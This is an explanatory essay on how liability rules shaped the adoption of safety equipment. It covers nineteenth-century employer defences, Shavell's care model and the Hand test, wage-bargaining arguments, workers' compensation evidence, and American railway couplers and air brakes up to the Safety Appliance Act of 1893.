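# Liability rules and the adoption of safety equipment in hazardous industries, from factories to AI

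## Accident liability and the three employer defences

Accident liability is the part of the law that decides who bears the loss when an activity injures someone. A firm pays nothing for an injury if the loss stays with the victim, but if a court or a statute moves the loss to the firm, a guard or a brake that prevents accidents saves it money. Judges and legislators in Britain and the United States worked out many of the rules for railways, factories and mines between the 1830s and the 1910s. Lawmakers now face the same choice of rules for artificial intelligence.

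A death in a Virginia coal mine in 1916 shows how the rules differ. Jim Hurd was cutting and loading coal for the Stonega Coke and Coal Company when he heard the roof creaking overhead. Later that day he left his workplace in the mine to help another man, Bill Donnelly, move a tie for the coal-car track. A piece of slate fell from the roof and hit him, and he died soon afterwards, leaving a widow and infant children. *Framing the Issues* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) follows his family's claim through the law of the time and the law that replaced it.

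### What the family had to prove

Virginia still judged employers by negligence, so an employer was liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Hurd's family had to prove that Stonega had failed in its duty and that this failure caused his death. An employer's duties included providing a safe workplace, safe equipment and suitable co-workers, enforcing safety rules and warning of danger. The location helped the family because the slate fell in an entryway, where the company, not the miner, had to keep the roof safe. Stonega's own lawyers thought a court would probably find the company negligent. A family that won in court could in principle recover what the dead man would have earned over the rest of a normal life.

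Strict liability makes a party liable for harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Under that rule, the family would have had to prove only that the company's mining caused the death and how much they had lost. Nineteenth-century courts already applied it to firms that carried goods. Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, gave the reasons in an 1842 opinion, *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation*. The carrier was best able to guard the goods, and an owner whose goods vanished could seldom prove what had gone wrong. So the carrier paid for every loss except those caused by an act of God or a public enemy, and charged its customers for the risk.

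Under workers' compensation, employers pay fixed, limited benefits for every work injury regardless of fault, and workers generally give up the right to sue. Most American states adopted such laws in the 1910s. If Hurd had died in 1919, after Virginia's law took effect, his family would have had to show little more than that the accident happened at work. They would have received $100 for the funeral and half his weekly earnings, up to $10 a week, for 300 weeks, or at most $3,100 over nearly six years.

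Hurd's brother demanded $8,000, and after long negotiations Stonega paid $2,500, half to the widow and half to the children. The claim was a strong one for the time.

### The three defences

Even a worker who proved negligence could lose, because the employer had three defences. The legal historian Witt uses an old name for them, the "unholy trinity", in *The transformation of work and the law of workplace accidents, 1842-1910*.

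Assumption of risk is the defence that the injured person knew of the danger and accepted it. A steeplejack who tripped and fell from a steeple would probably have recovered nothing, since falling is a known hazard of the trade. Stonega could have argued that Hurd knew about slate falls when he took the job and that his wages already included pay for the danger.

The fellow-servant rule is the defence that a co-worker, not the employer, caused the injury. If Hurd had died in his own working place because another miner failed to prop the roof in time, the company could have told the family to sue that miner.

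Contributory negligence is the defence that the injured person's own carelessness helped to cause the injury. Even slight carelessness by the worker defeated the whole claim, however careless the employer had been. A motorman who took a turn too fast and hit a wall, for example, could recover nothing. The defence began outside the workplace. The legal historian Ranney (2021), in *The Burdens of All*, traces its American form partly to *Hartfield v. Roper* (1839), in which a sleigh near Utica, New York, ran into a two-year-old who had wandered onto the road. The court held the parents negligent for letting him out alone, counted their negligence as his, and refused him any damages.

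The other two defences grew out of a pair of cases about workers. *Priestley v. Fowler* (1837) is the first known recorded decision in which an employee sued an employer over a work injury (Stein, 2003, *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*). In May 1835 Thomas Fowler, a Lincolnshire butcher, sent his employee Charles Priestley out with a wagonload of mutton. The driver, William Beeton, protested that the load was dangerous, and Fowler called him "a damned fool". South of Peterborough the front axle gave way, and about four hundredweight of meat fell on Priestley, breaking his thigh and dislocating his shoulder. He was laid up at an inn for nineteen weeks, and the treatment cost £50.

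A jury awarded Priestley £100. The Court of Exchequer overturned the award in an opinion by its chief judge, Lord Abinger. He found no precedent, so he considered the consequences of ruling for Priestley. He reasoned that if a master owed his servant a sound wagon, he would soon also be liable for a drunken coachman, or for a chambermaid who put the servant in a damp bed. Abinger added that Priestley could have refused to ride and knew at least as well as Fowler whether the wagon would bear the load.

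Stein traces the English fellow-servant rule to an 1850 railway case, *Hutchinson v. York, Newcastle & Berwick Railway*, rather than to *Priestley*, which lawyers have long cited as its origin. Stein points out that nobody in *Priestley* blamed a fellow servant, either at trial or on appeal, and that the complaint was against Fowler himself for overloading the wagon. *Priestley* does contain the reasoning behind assumption of risk, along with Abinger's worry about making masters pay for the mistakes of everyone they employ.

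Shaw turned that worry into a rule. Nicholas Farwell drove engines for the Boston and Worcester railroad at $2 a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. On 30 October 1837 his train derailed at a switch that a switchman named Whitcomb had allegedly left in the wrong position, and a wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. To get a ruling on the law, both sides agreed to assume that Whitcomb had been careless. A stranger whom Whitcomb had injured could have sued the railroad, because employers were liable to strangers for what their employees did. Shaw held that this rule did not cover fellow employees, whose rights came from their contracts. A man who takes a dangerous job, he reasoned, accepts its ordinary risks, including careless colleagues, and the law presumed that "the compensation is adjusted accordingly".

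Shaw also argued that workers' influence over one another protected them better than a right to damages would, because people who work together can watch one another, report bad conduct and leave if the employer ignores them. Farwell's lawyers replied that an engine driver cannot supervise a switchman miles down the line. Shaw answered that no court could draw a workable line between departments, because men at separate fires in a blacksmith's shop may be quite independent, while men hundreds of feet apart in a ropewalk may be working on the same rope. His answer addresses how the rule would be administered, but leaves the driver with no way to protect himself from the switchman. Shaw's two reasons for holding carriers of goods strictly liable, control over the danger and the difficulty of proof, also seem to fit the railroad at least as well as they fit Farwell.

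Shaw left some questions open, including whether a railroad would have to pay for an injury from a defective engine, but the rule spread from railways to factories. In another Massachusetts case, *Albro v. Agawam Canal Co* (1850), Fletcher applied it against a cotton-mill worker who fell ill when gas filled her workroom, even though the careless fellow servant was the mill's superintendent. Many courts later came to treat a supervisor's negligence as the employer's own.

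The defences have modern supporters in Richard Posner and William Landes, who apply economics to law. They argue that each defence gave workers a reason to take care, to report dangerous colleagues, or to bargain for higher pay and buy insurance with it. Their argument depends on workers knowing the risks and being able to afford to go to court. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, point out that Landes and Posner did not formally model what happens when workers lack that knowledge or when lawsuits are expensive.

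### What workers recovered around 1900

Between about 1907 and 1918, state commissions and independent investigators studied what happened to the families of men who died at work. Fishback and Kantor combined surveys from New York, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Minnesota and Illinois, excluding railroad workers. On a weighted average, 44.5 percent of the families received nothing from the employer, with shares ranging from 22 percent in Minnesota to 61 percent in Illinois.

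Families received an average of 0.56 of a year's earnings, counting those who got nothing. Fishback's overview of the period gives an average of about one year's income, but only for families who received something. The two figures are consistent because a little over half of the families were paid. In three of four detailed samples, fewer than 1 percent of families received more than four years' earnings; in the fourth, from Minnesota, nearly 9 percent did.

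Negligence law does not require compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault, so the unpaid families do not prove that the system failed by its own standard. Investigators who sorted accidents by cause blamed employers for anywhere from 0.2 to 47.8 percent of them. The size of the payments is better evidence. A dead worker's future wages were worth ten to twenty times his annual earnings, so an average payment of 0.56 of a year's earnings per death would be full compensation only if employers were legally liable in roughly 3 to 6 percent of deaths. That is possible, given how much the defences excluded, but it is near the bottom of the investigators' range.

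The records are poorer for workers who survived, because investigators relied on employers to report injuries and many did not. In the available surveys, about 40 percent of injured workers received nothing, and the true share was probably higher.

Few of these claims reached a judge. In Minnesota in 1909 and 1910, the parties settled 89 percent of fatal cases and 99 percent of temporary injury cases out of court. A final decision could take four years, and a widow needed money at once. The witnesses often worked for the same employer and feared for their jobs. A lawyer typically took a quarter to a third of what the family received, though only eight of the 45 families in the Minnesota sample had any legal expenses. Employers who carried liability insurance also complained, because only 25 to 40 cents of every dollar they paid in premiums reached injured workers. The rest went to litigation,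 administration and insurers' profits.

Legal costs mattered even when nobody sued, because they determined whose threat to sue an employer had to take seriously. Suppose a worker has lost $70 in wages and has an even chance of winning it back in court, so his claim is worth $35 on average. If going to court would cost him $50, the employer can safely offer nothing, however careless the foreman was. If the same worker has lost a hand and could win $2,000, the employer has good reason to settle. How much the employer offers depends on what each side knows about the accident and the likely verdict.

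*Nonfatal Accident Compensation and the Common Law* (Kantor and Fishback, 1995) tested this account on injuries to Michigan workers from 1896 to 1903. Nearly two-thirds of the roughly 1,500 workers received nothing. The chance of payment rose once an injury was severe enough for the expected award to exceed the worker's legal costs. The evidence that the defences themselves affected payment was weaker. A worker's own carelessness lowered his chance of payment by an estimated 29 percentage points at most, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Workers in more dangerous jobs, against whom assumption of risk should have been easiest to argue, were no less likely to be paid. Larger firms paid more often, perhaps because an injured worker there could more easily blame a supervisor or a stranger from another department, which weakened the fellow-servant defence.

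Some of the Michigan payments had little to do with the law. Of the workers who missed five days or fewer, 32 percent received wage benefits, compared with 30 percent of those who missed more than 120 days. A few days' pay was too little to sue over, so these employers were probably paying to keep good workers. Similarly, Stonega paid about half of the 80 injured miners whose claims its lawyers thought it would win, as well as all 52 whose claims they thought it might lose.

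### Did the old law subsidise industry?

Many historians have thought that judges favoured employers by allowing these defences. Lawrence Friedman, quoted by Fishback and Kantor, wrote in his history of American law that the rules came close to the position that "corporate enterprise should be flatly immune from actions for personal injury". Morton Horwitz made the broader claim, which Wahl has re-examined, that judges before the Civil War remade the common law to favour commerce and industry and put the burden of economic growth on weaker groups, which would include injured railroad workers.

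The legal historian Gary Schwartz tested the claim against state appeal court decisions, first in New Hampshire and California and then in Delaware, Maryland and South Carolina, and rejected the idea that judges had favoured major industries. Some of the cases in Ranney also fit the subsidy account poorly. Ohio's supreme court refused in 1851 to follow *Farwell*, calling it contrary to "the general principles of law and justice". Indiana's supreme court applied the fellow-servant rule only to workers in the same department, a distinction Shaw had thought unworkable. In the 1850s, Georgia's supreme court began to reduce a careless victim's damages instead of denying them entirely. Several Southern courts would not apply the fellow-servant rule to enslaved workers whom their owners had hired out, which protected the owners' property but did not help the injured workers.

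*Priestley* is also an awkward starting point for the subsidy account, since the defendant was a butcher who went bankrupt before the case ended. Munsell (2025) argues in *Bad Precedent* that Abinger wanted to defend property and the social order against servants who sued their masters, and finds no reliable evidence that he meant to protect new industries. Ranney puts more weight on the belief, common in America at the time, that free workers should answer for their own choices, though he thinks many judges also wanted to encourage enterprise.

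Schwartz's evidence is mainly about what judges intended. It is a weaker guide to what employers paid, because appeal courts saw only a small and unusual fraction of accidents. The settlement surveys are a better guide, and they suggest that injured workers and their families bore most of the loss, whatever the judges intended. Fishback and Kantor estimate that workers' compensation later raised employers' payments to victims' families to between one and a half and three times the old level.

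Employers paid for some of the danger in advance, through wages. Expected loss is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it does. In Kansas in the 1880s, men in more dangerous industries earned enough extra to cover 63 percent of their added expected loss. The figure was 38 percent in Maine in 1890 and 220 percent in a California sample. Shaw's presumption about pay was partly right for men, and to that extent the settlements overstate the subsidy. Fishback and Kantor found no such premium for women in Indianapolis in 1892 or for children in New Jersey in 1903, possibly because their jobs were less dangerous and varied less in risk.

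## How a liability rule enters the decision to buy a safety device

An employer that pays for part of the harm from accidents can save money by preventing them, and it saves more when its share is larger. In a hypothetical example, a factory owner can fit a guard to a machine for $40 a year. The guard cuts the yearly chance of an injury that costs a worker $5,000 from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected loss falls from $100 a year to $25, so the guard prevents $75 of expected harm a year for $40.

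### The care model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard economic model of this choice. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss if the accident happens. More spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The best level of care minimises the total cost

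x + p(x)L,

which is the cost of care plus the expected loss. Economists write this level as x*. At x*, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, and any further spending costs more than it saves. Some accidents usually still happen at x*. In the example, the total cost is $100 without the guard and $65 with it, and $25 of the $65 is harm that the guard does not prevent.

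The simplest version of the model assumes that firms care only about average costs, that courts make no mistakes, that lawsuits cost nothing and that every firm can pay what it owes. A firm that would go bankrupt after a large accident has less reason to take care than the model implies.

### The Hand test

Under negligence, a court has to decide how much care was reasonable. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal over a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944, the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges moored outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its lines, then cast off the line joining its row of barges to the next. The *Anna C*'s own lines gave way, and wind and tide carried all six barges against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*'s hull. Two nearby tugs had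 pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury it would then cause (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand put no figures on them. He accepted that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and left open whether anyone had to stay aboard at night. But because tugs were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour, the court held that the *Anna C* should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. Its owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

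As Hand wrote it, the test compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss. In the guard example, the expected loss without a guard is $100, so the test would require a $90 guard even though it would prevent only $75 of harm. To arrive at x*, a court has to compare the cost of a precaution with the reduction in expected loss. The Hand test then agrees with the care model, because both call for every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

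### Why both rules can lead to the same care

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its own care and for all the harm it causes. Its expected cost, x + p(x)L, is the same as society's in the model, so it chooses the socially optimal level of care, x*.

Under negligence, suppose that courts set the standard of due care at x*. A firm that meets the standard pays only x*, so it gains nothing by spending more. A firm that spends less is negligent and pays x + p(x)L, which is at least x* + p(x*)L and therefore more than x*. So the firm chooses x* under this rule too. Shavell credits the result to Brown's 1973 work.

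The factory owner buys the guard under both rules. Strict liability costs the owner $65 a year with the guard and $100 without it. Under negligence, the owner pays only $40 for the guard, because buying it ends the liability, but still pays $100 without it. Buying the guard therefore saves $35 under strict liability and $60 under negligence. If courts judge care accurately, negligence gives the owner a larger reward for meeting the standard.

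Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm the accident did, but under negligence it must also determine the best level of care and what the firm actually did. If a court cannot observe a precaution, it cannot include it in the negligence standard, and the firm has too little reason to take it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. His earlier article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980), makes the same point about research into safer technology. If courts do not ask how much a firm spent looking for better devices, the negligence rule will not make it spend enough. Strict liability avoids both problems because the firm pays for the harm whatever it failed to do.

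In the model, no firm loses a negligence case, because every firm takes exactly the care that courts require. Real firms do lose such cases, so firms or courts must sometimes misjudge what the standard is or whether a firm has met it.

### How much of the dangerous activity takes place

The rules also differ in how they affect the amount people drive, which was the main subject of Shavell's 1980 article. Even a careful driver may hit a pedestrian, and the more he drives, the more likely this is. Under negligence he owes nothing for such accidents, so he ignores them when he decides how much to drive. He will take a trip even if it is worth less to him than the danger it creates for other people. Under strict liability he pays for these accidents, so he drives only when the trip is worth the expected payment.

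Businesses pass the same distortion on through their prices. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers don't have to pay for accidents, so competition keeps fares low and people take too many taxis. Strict liability raises the fare by the expected harm to pedestrians, so people take fewer rides.

In the model, let z be the number of times a firm carries on its activity and b(z) the benefit it gets. The net benefit to society is b(z) − z[x + p(x)L]. A strictly liable firm maximises this whole expression, so it chooses both care and activity correctly. A firm under negligence meets the standard and then maximises b(z) − zx*, which leaves out the cost of the remaining accidents, so it carries on the activity too often. Suppose the machine in the example endangers passers-by instead of workers, and earns $50 a year before any safety costs. With the guard fitted, care and accidents together cost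 $65 a year, which is $15 more than the machine earns. A strictly liable owner would scrap the machine to avoid that loss. Under negligence the owner pays only the $40 for the guard, makes $10 a year and keeps the machine running.

Courts could in theory treat excessive activity as negligence, but they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce, and Shavell doubts that they know enough to do so. He shows that they could partly make up for not limiting activity directly by requiring more care than x*, which makes the activity more expensive.

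The distinction also helps explain where the law already uses strict liability, such as for explosives and wild animals. These activities are dangerous and easy to single out, and the victims are usually going about their ordinary lives. Courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. The 1980 model supports this argument to the extent that the excess grows with the expected harm that remains after due care, which a common activity can cause as easily as a rare one.

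### When the victim can also take care

Many accidents depend on what the victim does. Oi's *On the Economics of Industrial Safety* cites a 1971 Wisconsin study that attributed nearly 45 percent of a sample of industrial accidents to workers' own actions and less than 25 percent to identifiable physical hazards. If y is the cost of the victim's care, the aim becomes to minimise x + y + p(x, y)L.

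In this model, strict liability without any defence gives the victim no reason to take care, because the injurer compensates the victim for the whole loss. The model overstates the problem, since real workers want to protect their hands even if they would be compensated for an injury. Adding the defence of contributory negligence solves the problem even within the model. The worker takes due care to keep the right to compensation, and the employer takes due care because it pays for the accidents that still happen.

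In this model, a negligence rule gives employers and workers the right incentives without the defence. The employer takes due care to avoid liability, and the worker, who then bears the cost of any remaining accidents, also has reason to be careful. Posner and Landes argue that the defence gave workers a reason to take care, but their argument requires some departure from the ideal case, such as employers who often fell short of due care and would have had to pay compensation without it.

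No liability rule can get both sides' level of activity right. Drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss from an accident to drive or walk the right amount. Lawmakers therefore have to choose whose activity matters more. This is less of a problem at work because, as Shavell points out, employees' only relevant decision is often how careful to be.

### When victims recover only part of the loss

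The examples so far assume that the employer pays either the whole loss or nothing. Under the old employers' liability law, many victims received nothing and most of the others received a fraction of their loss. Suppose half of the injured workers recover a quarter of their loss. On average the employer pays an eighth of the harm, or $12.50 a year without the guard and about $3.12 with it. The guard saves the employer $9.38 and costs $40, so the employer does not buy it.

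Now suppose a new law requires the employer to pay every victim two-thirds of the loss. The expected payments are $66.67 without the guard and $16.67 with it. The guard saves the employer $50, so the employer buys it. The guard is worth its price to the employer once the employer bears a little over 53 percent of the harm.

The example raises the employer's share more than fivefold, which exaggerates the change that workers' compensation made. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor 2000) reports that Wisconsin employers paid about 25 cents per $100 of payroll for lost wages and medical care in 1906, before the state's law, and 82 cents in 1913, after it. In Virginia, where benefits were low, the Stonega coal company's payments rose from 97 cents per $100 to about $1.70. A proportional increase as large as Wisconsin's would raise the saving from the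 guard to about $31, and the employer would still not buy it. A new rule changes the decision only for devices whose price lies between the old saving and the new one.

Employers also have accident costs that do not depend on liability. Machines break, production stops, and the firm has to find and train a replacement for the injured worker. Oi cites an estimate that these indirect costs may be two to five times as large as the compensation payment. These costs give an employer some reason to buy guards under any liability rule, and a change in compensation alters only part of what an accident costs the firm.

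### The bargaining objection

These calculations leave out wages. If workers know that a machine is dangerous, they may demand extra pay to work at it, and then the employer is already paying for the danger. Shaw relied on this idea in *Farwell* when he presumed that pay had been adjusted for risk.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes the general argument with the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, he pays that $3 in damages. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 a year to keep only two steers, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. He therefore has the same reason to limit the herd either way. The argument also applies to safety equipment, such as a fence that costs $9 a year. Four steers destroy $10 of crops a year, so the fence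 is worth building. A liable rancher would pay for it, and if he were not liable, the farmer would be willing to. The law affects which of them is richer, but not the size of the herd or whether there is a fence.

Coase assumed at this stage that bargaining costs nothing. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* points out that he went on to reject that assumption as unrealistic.

Oi applied the argument to workplaces in 1974. If workers bear the cost of injuries, a dangerous job has to pay more than a safe one, and in competitive labour markets the difference equals the expected loss. If the employer bears the cost, it pays compensation for injuries instead of the extra wages. Its total labour cost and the number of injuries are the same in both cases. Making the work safer saves the firm money either way, through lower wages or lower compensation. Chelius, in *The Control of Industrial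 Accidents*, gives the example of a state abolishing the fellow-servant rule. Workers become more likely to recover damages after an accident, and the extra pay they demand for dangerous work falls to match.

In the guard example, workers under the old law bear seven-eighths of the harm, so the guard reduces their expected loss by $65.62 a year. If they know this and bargain over it, the employer can pay them that much less. The employer also saves $9.38 in compensation, for a total of $75, and buys the guard without any change in the law. If wages reflect only a fifth of the workers' risk, the guard saves the employer $13.12 in wages and $22.50 in all, and the employer does not buy it.

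| Rule | Risk reflected in wages | Saved in compensation | Saved in wages | Total saving | Buys the $40 guard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of victims recover a quarter | None | $9.38 | $0 | $9.38 | No |
| Half of victims recover a quarter | One-fifth | $9.38 | $13.12 | $22.50 | No |
| Half of victims recover a quarter | All | $9.38 | $65.62 | $75.00 | Yes |
| All victims recover two-thirds | None | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 | Yes |
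| All victims recover two-thirds | One-fifth | $50.00 | $5.00 | $55.00 | Yes |
| All victims recover two-thirds | All | $50.00 | $25.00 | $75.00 | Yes |

The new law makes a difference to this guard only if wages reflect less than about 47 percent of the risk that workers bear.

Shavell compares how strict liability, negligence and no liability affect care, depending on what workers know about the risk. If workers know the risk at each firm, all three lead to the right amount of care. If they know only the average risk, a firm with no liability takes too little. Applicants cannot tell which firms fit guards, so fitting them does not let a firm pay lower wages than its competitors. Negligence and strict liability still lead to the right amount of care, because the threat of paying damages gives firms a reason to take it. If workers misjudge even the average risk, negligence still produces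 due care, but too many or too few people take dangerous jobs. Strict liability avoids that problem as well, at least for losses that money can make good.

Shavell thinks courts should not allow the assumption-of-risk defence against people who know the average danger and go ahead. They have accepted the risk in a sense, but their acceptance gives an individual firm no reason to be safer than the rest.

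In defense of the bargaining argument, Oi notes that employers in safe industries gain by telling workers about the dangers elsewhere. He also thinks that workers should know fairly well which industries are dangerous, because the ranking changes little over time. In 1970 there were 2.4 injuries per million hours worked in banking and 63.9 in refuse collection. Chelius adds that not every worker needs to understand the risk, since the marginal worker, the one the firm must pay just enough to attract, sets the premium. These replies make it likely that wages differ between industries, but they are much weaker evidence that a worker would accept lower pay from a factory owner who had just fitted a guard.

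### Evidence from wages

Some of the wage premiums men earned for dangerous work in Kansas, Maine and California were above the 47 percent needed to justify buying the guard, and others were below it. But these premiums come from comparisons between industries, the kind of knowledge Oi describes.

Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. Workers who are good at avoiding danger may choose risky, well-paid jobs, which makes the premium look too large. More productive workers may choose jobs that are both safer and better paid, which can make danger appear to lower wages. Anderson (2021), in *Unions and compensating wage differentials for workplace accident risk*, reduced these problems by following the same 838 railwaymen at three companies in England and Wales from 1902 to 1912. The men's extra pay for the risk of death rose as the largest railway union grew, but they received none for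 the risk of non-fatal injury. If other employers were similar, a device that mostly prevented non-fatal injuries would have saved them little or nothing in wages.

Workers' compensation laws provide a more direct test, because they suddenly raised what an injured worker could expect to receive. If the bargaining argument is right, wages should have fallen in return. One employer in Washington state expected this, saying that the cost of the state's 1911 law "will come from the laboring man by necessary reduction of wage scale". Fishback and Kantor tested the prediction using wages in coal mining, lumber and the building trades, comparing states and years while allowing for product prices and other influences.

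In coal mining, hourly pay fell by an estimated $1.72 for every $1 increase in expected benefits. Insuring $1 of benefits cost employers about $1.67, so miners seem to have borne the full cost of the insurance. Lumber workers' pay fell by about $1.04 for the same increase. In the building trades, where the data came from union contracts, wages did not fall measurably. This may be partly because the data end in 1913 and unions renegotiated their contracts only every two or three years.

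In coal mining, the main estimate is that wages fell by $2.68 per dollar of benefits in a district with no union members and by 44 cents in a fully unionised one. A different form of the statistical model, using the same years, gives a fall of $2.29 without a union and $2.80 with one, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. When Fishback and Kantor used only the years before 1916, to avoid wartime changes in union membership, union miners lost less in both versions of the model. The union effect is therefore plausible, but the estimates are fairly fragile. Wages can fall by more than $1 per dollar of benefits because workers who fear a large loss will give up more than the average value of a benefit to be sure of getting it.

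The results support the bargaining argument about who paid, but they are weaker evidence on whether the laws gave employers a reason to buy guards. A public statute set the benefits for a whole state, so workers could take them into account without knowing anything about a particular factory. In the guard example, suppose the new law raises the expected payment for an unguarded machine from $12.50 to $66.67, and wages throughout the state fall by the difference, $54.17. An owner without a guard is no worse off than before. But if he now buys one, his expected payment falls by $50 and the wage he has to pay stays the same. The law has given him a reason to buy the guard even though his workers have paid for their own benefits, provided that his insurance premium falls when his accidents do.

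Wage offsets would make the law irrelevant to safety only if pay had already varied with each firm's precautions. Fishback and Kantor's data are state averages and city pay scales, so they cannot show whether it had.

### British coal mines, 1873 to 1914

Accident data offer another test of the objection. Veljanovski (2021), in *The Impact of Employers' Liability on 19th‐Century U.K. Coalmining Fatalities*, studied death rates and wages in British coal mining from 1873 to 1914. The Employers' Liability Act 1880 and the Workmen's Compensation Act 1897 both increased employers' liability in that period. He found little evidence that either law affected the death rate, and some statistical evidence that falling wages had offset the new payments.

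This is what the bargaining argument predicts, and it is the best historical evidence for it here. But it comes from one industry in one country, and the death rate was changing for other reasons. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, argue that better safety lamps, ventilation and other small improvements reduced some kinds of fatal accident in European mines. Those changes would make an effect of the law hard to detect. Another possible explanation for the absence of an effect is that preventing more deaths would have cost mine owners more than it would have saved them in new payments, as with the guard under a Wisconsin-sized increase.

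Fishback and Kantor report studies that link American compensation laws to fewer deaths in manufacturing but more in coal mining. If bargaining had made the liability rule irrelevant, the death rate should not have changed in either industry.

### People who have no contract with the firm

The bargaining argument does not apply to passers-by. They neither work for the factory nor buy from it, so no wage or price can adjust to the danger they face. To strike a bargain like the one between the rancher and the farmer, the owner would have to find everyone the machine might injure and agree terms with each of them before any accident. Because of this difficulty, Shavell assumes that strangers do not bargain.

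Harvard's *Legal Theory*, a guide to law and economics, describes a person who could install a device to protect a neighbour. The device is worth more than it costs, but someone who does not have to pay for the neighbour's injury will not install it. The factory owner is in the same position if the machine endangers people in the street. With the old rates of recovery, the guard saves the owner $9.38 however well the passers-by understand the risk, so the owner leaves the machine unguarded. If the owner has to pay for all the harm, the guard saves the owner $75.

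Shaw drew a similar line in *Farwell* between strangers and employees. But to bargain for the right amount of extra pay, Farwell would have needed to know how carefully this particular railroad chose and supervised its switchmen.

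## Removing the employer's defences: railway couplers and brakes

In the 1880s, American railwaymen joined most freight cars with an iron link and pin. A brakeman stood between two cars as one rolled towards the other, guided the link into a socket on the approaching car and dropped the pin through it. If he was slow, the cars crushed his hand or body. Few cars had handholds, and coupler designs varied. People judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993).

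Braking was also dangerous, because brakemen slowed a freight train by climbing onto the roofs of the moving cars and turning a brake wheel on each one. Some fell, and others struck bridges or other overhead obstructions. Aldrich (2001), in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States*, explains that American railways mainly carried freight because distances were long and the population was sparse, and that freight traffic exposed trainmen to coupling and braking far more than passenger traffic did.

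Two inventions could keep men out of these places. Ely Janney's coupler had a hinged iron jaw at each end of the car. The jaws locked together when two cars met, and a man at the side of the train could release them with a lever. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869 but, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*, had trouble persuading railway officials that air could stop a train. In his later, automatic version, compressed air in a pipe along the train kept the brakes off. The engine driver let air out to apply the brakes on every connected car, and if the train broke in two, the loss of pressure stopped both parts.

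### Why one railway gained little

By 1889, more than nine in ten American passenger locomotives (7,706 of 8,079) and passenger cars (23,540 of 25,665) had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8 percent of freight cars did. This was partly because Westinghouse did not adapt the brake to long freight trains until about 1887. Passengers could also sue a railway without facing the fellow-servant rule. Adoption was also harder for freight cars because they travelled over many companies' lines and ran in trains with other companies' cars.

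An automatic coupler removes the danger only if the next car has one that fits it. If a tenth of the country's freight cars have automatic couplers of the same type, and trains mix cars at random, a newly equipped car will couple automatically about one time in ten. A man will still have to go between the cars the other nine times. If nine-tenths of all cars have the coupler, the same purchase removes the danger nine times in ten. So the first railways to buy couplers got the least safety for their money. Brakes had a similar problem, because the engine driver could not control the brakes on any car behind one without an air pipe.

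The owner of a car also shared the benefit of a better coupler with other companies, because the coupler protected another railway's brakemen while the car was on that railway's line. The law gave the owner little reason to care about those workers. In a North Carolina case published by case.law, the court held that a railway receiving another company's car had to repair any defect that an ordinary inspection would reveal, or else refuse the car, so responsibility to the workers fell on the company using it. A railway that bought a better coupler therefore kept only part of what it saved in compensation, whereas a factory owner who buys a guard keeps the whole saving.

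Railways had little money to save by preventing coupling accidents. Aldrich estimates that before 1908 a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200. At that rate, the deaths of 310 trainmen in coupling accidents in 1893 cost the country's railways about $62,000 in total. Non-fatal injuries added to this, but the courts treated the ordinary dangers of coupling as a risk the brakeman had assumed.

The equipment made railways more productive, which gave them a better financial reason to buy it. Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes* calls heavy freight trains "absolutely unsafe" at almost any speed without air brakes, so a railway that wanted to run them needed the brakes. Aldrich reports that railways began fitting the new brakes and couplers to freight cars after 1888 to improve both productivity and safety.

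### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

By the mid-1880s several states had passed railway safety laws, but their requirements conflicted, and some railway managers began to prefer a national standard. The Master Car Builders' Association worked on a coupler standard. A small group of regulators, workers and managers campaigned for the new equipment with strong union support. Railways generally opposed legislation because of its cost and its likely effect on operations. In 1889 and 1890 the new Interstate Commerce Commission published its first accident statistics, which showed how many trainmen were dying.

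On 2 March 1893 Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually known as the Safety Appliance Act. From 1 January 1898, every locomotive in interstate traffic had to have a power brake on its driving wheels and equipment to operate the train's brakes. Each train had to have enough cars with power brakes for the engine driver to control its speed without brakemen using the hand brakes. From the same date, every car had to have couplers "coupling automatically by impact", which men could release without going between the cars. Handholds had to be in place by 1 July 1895.

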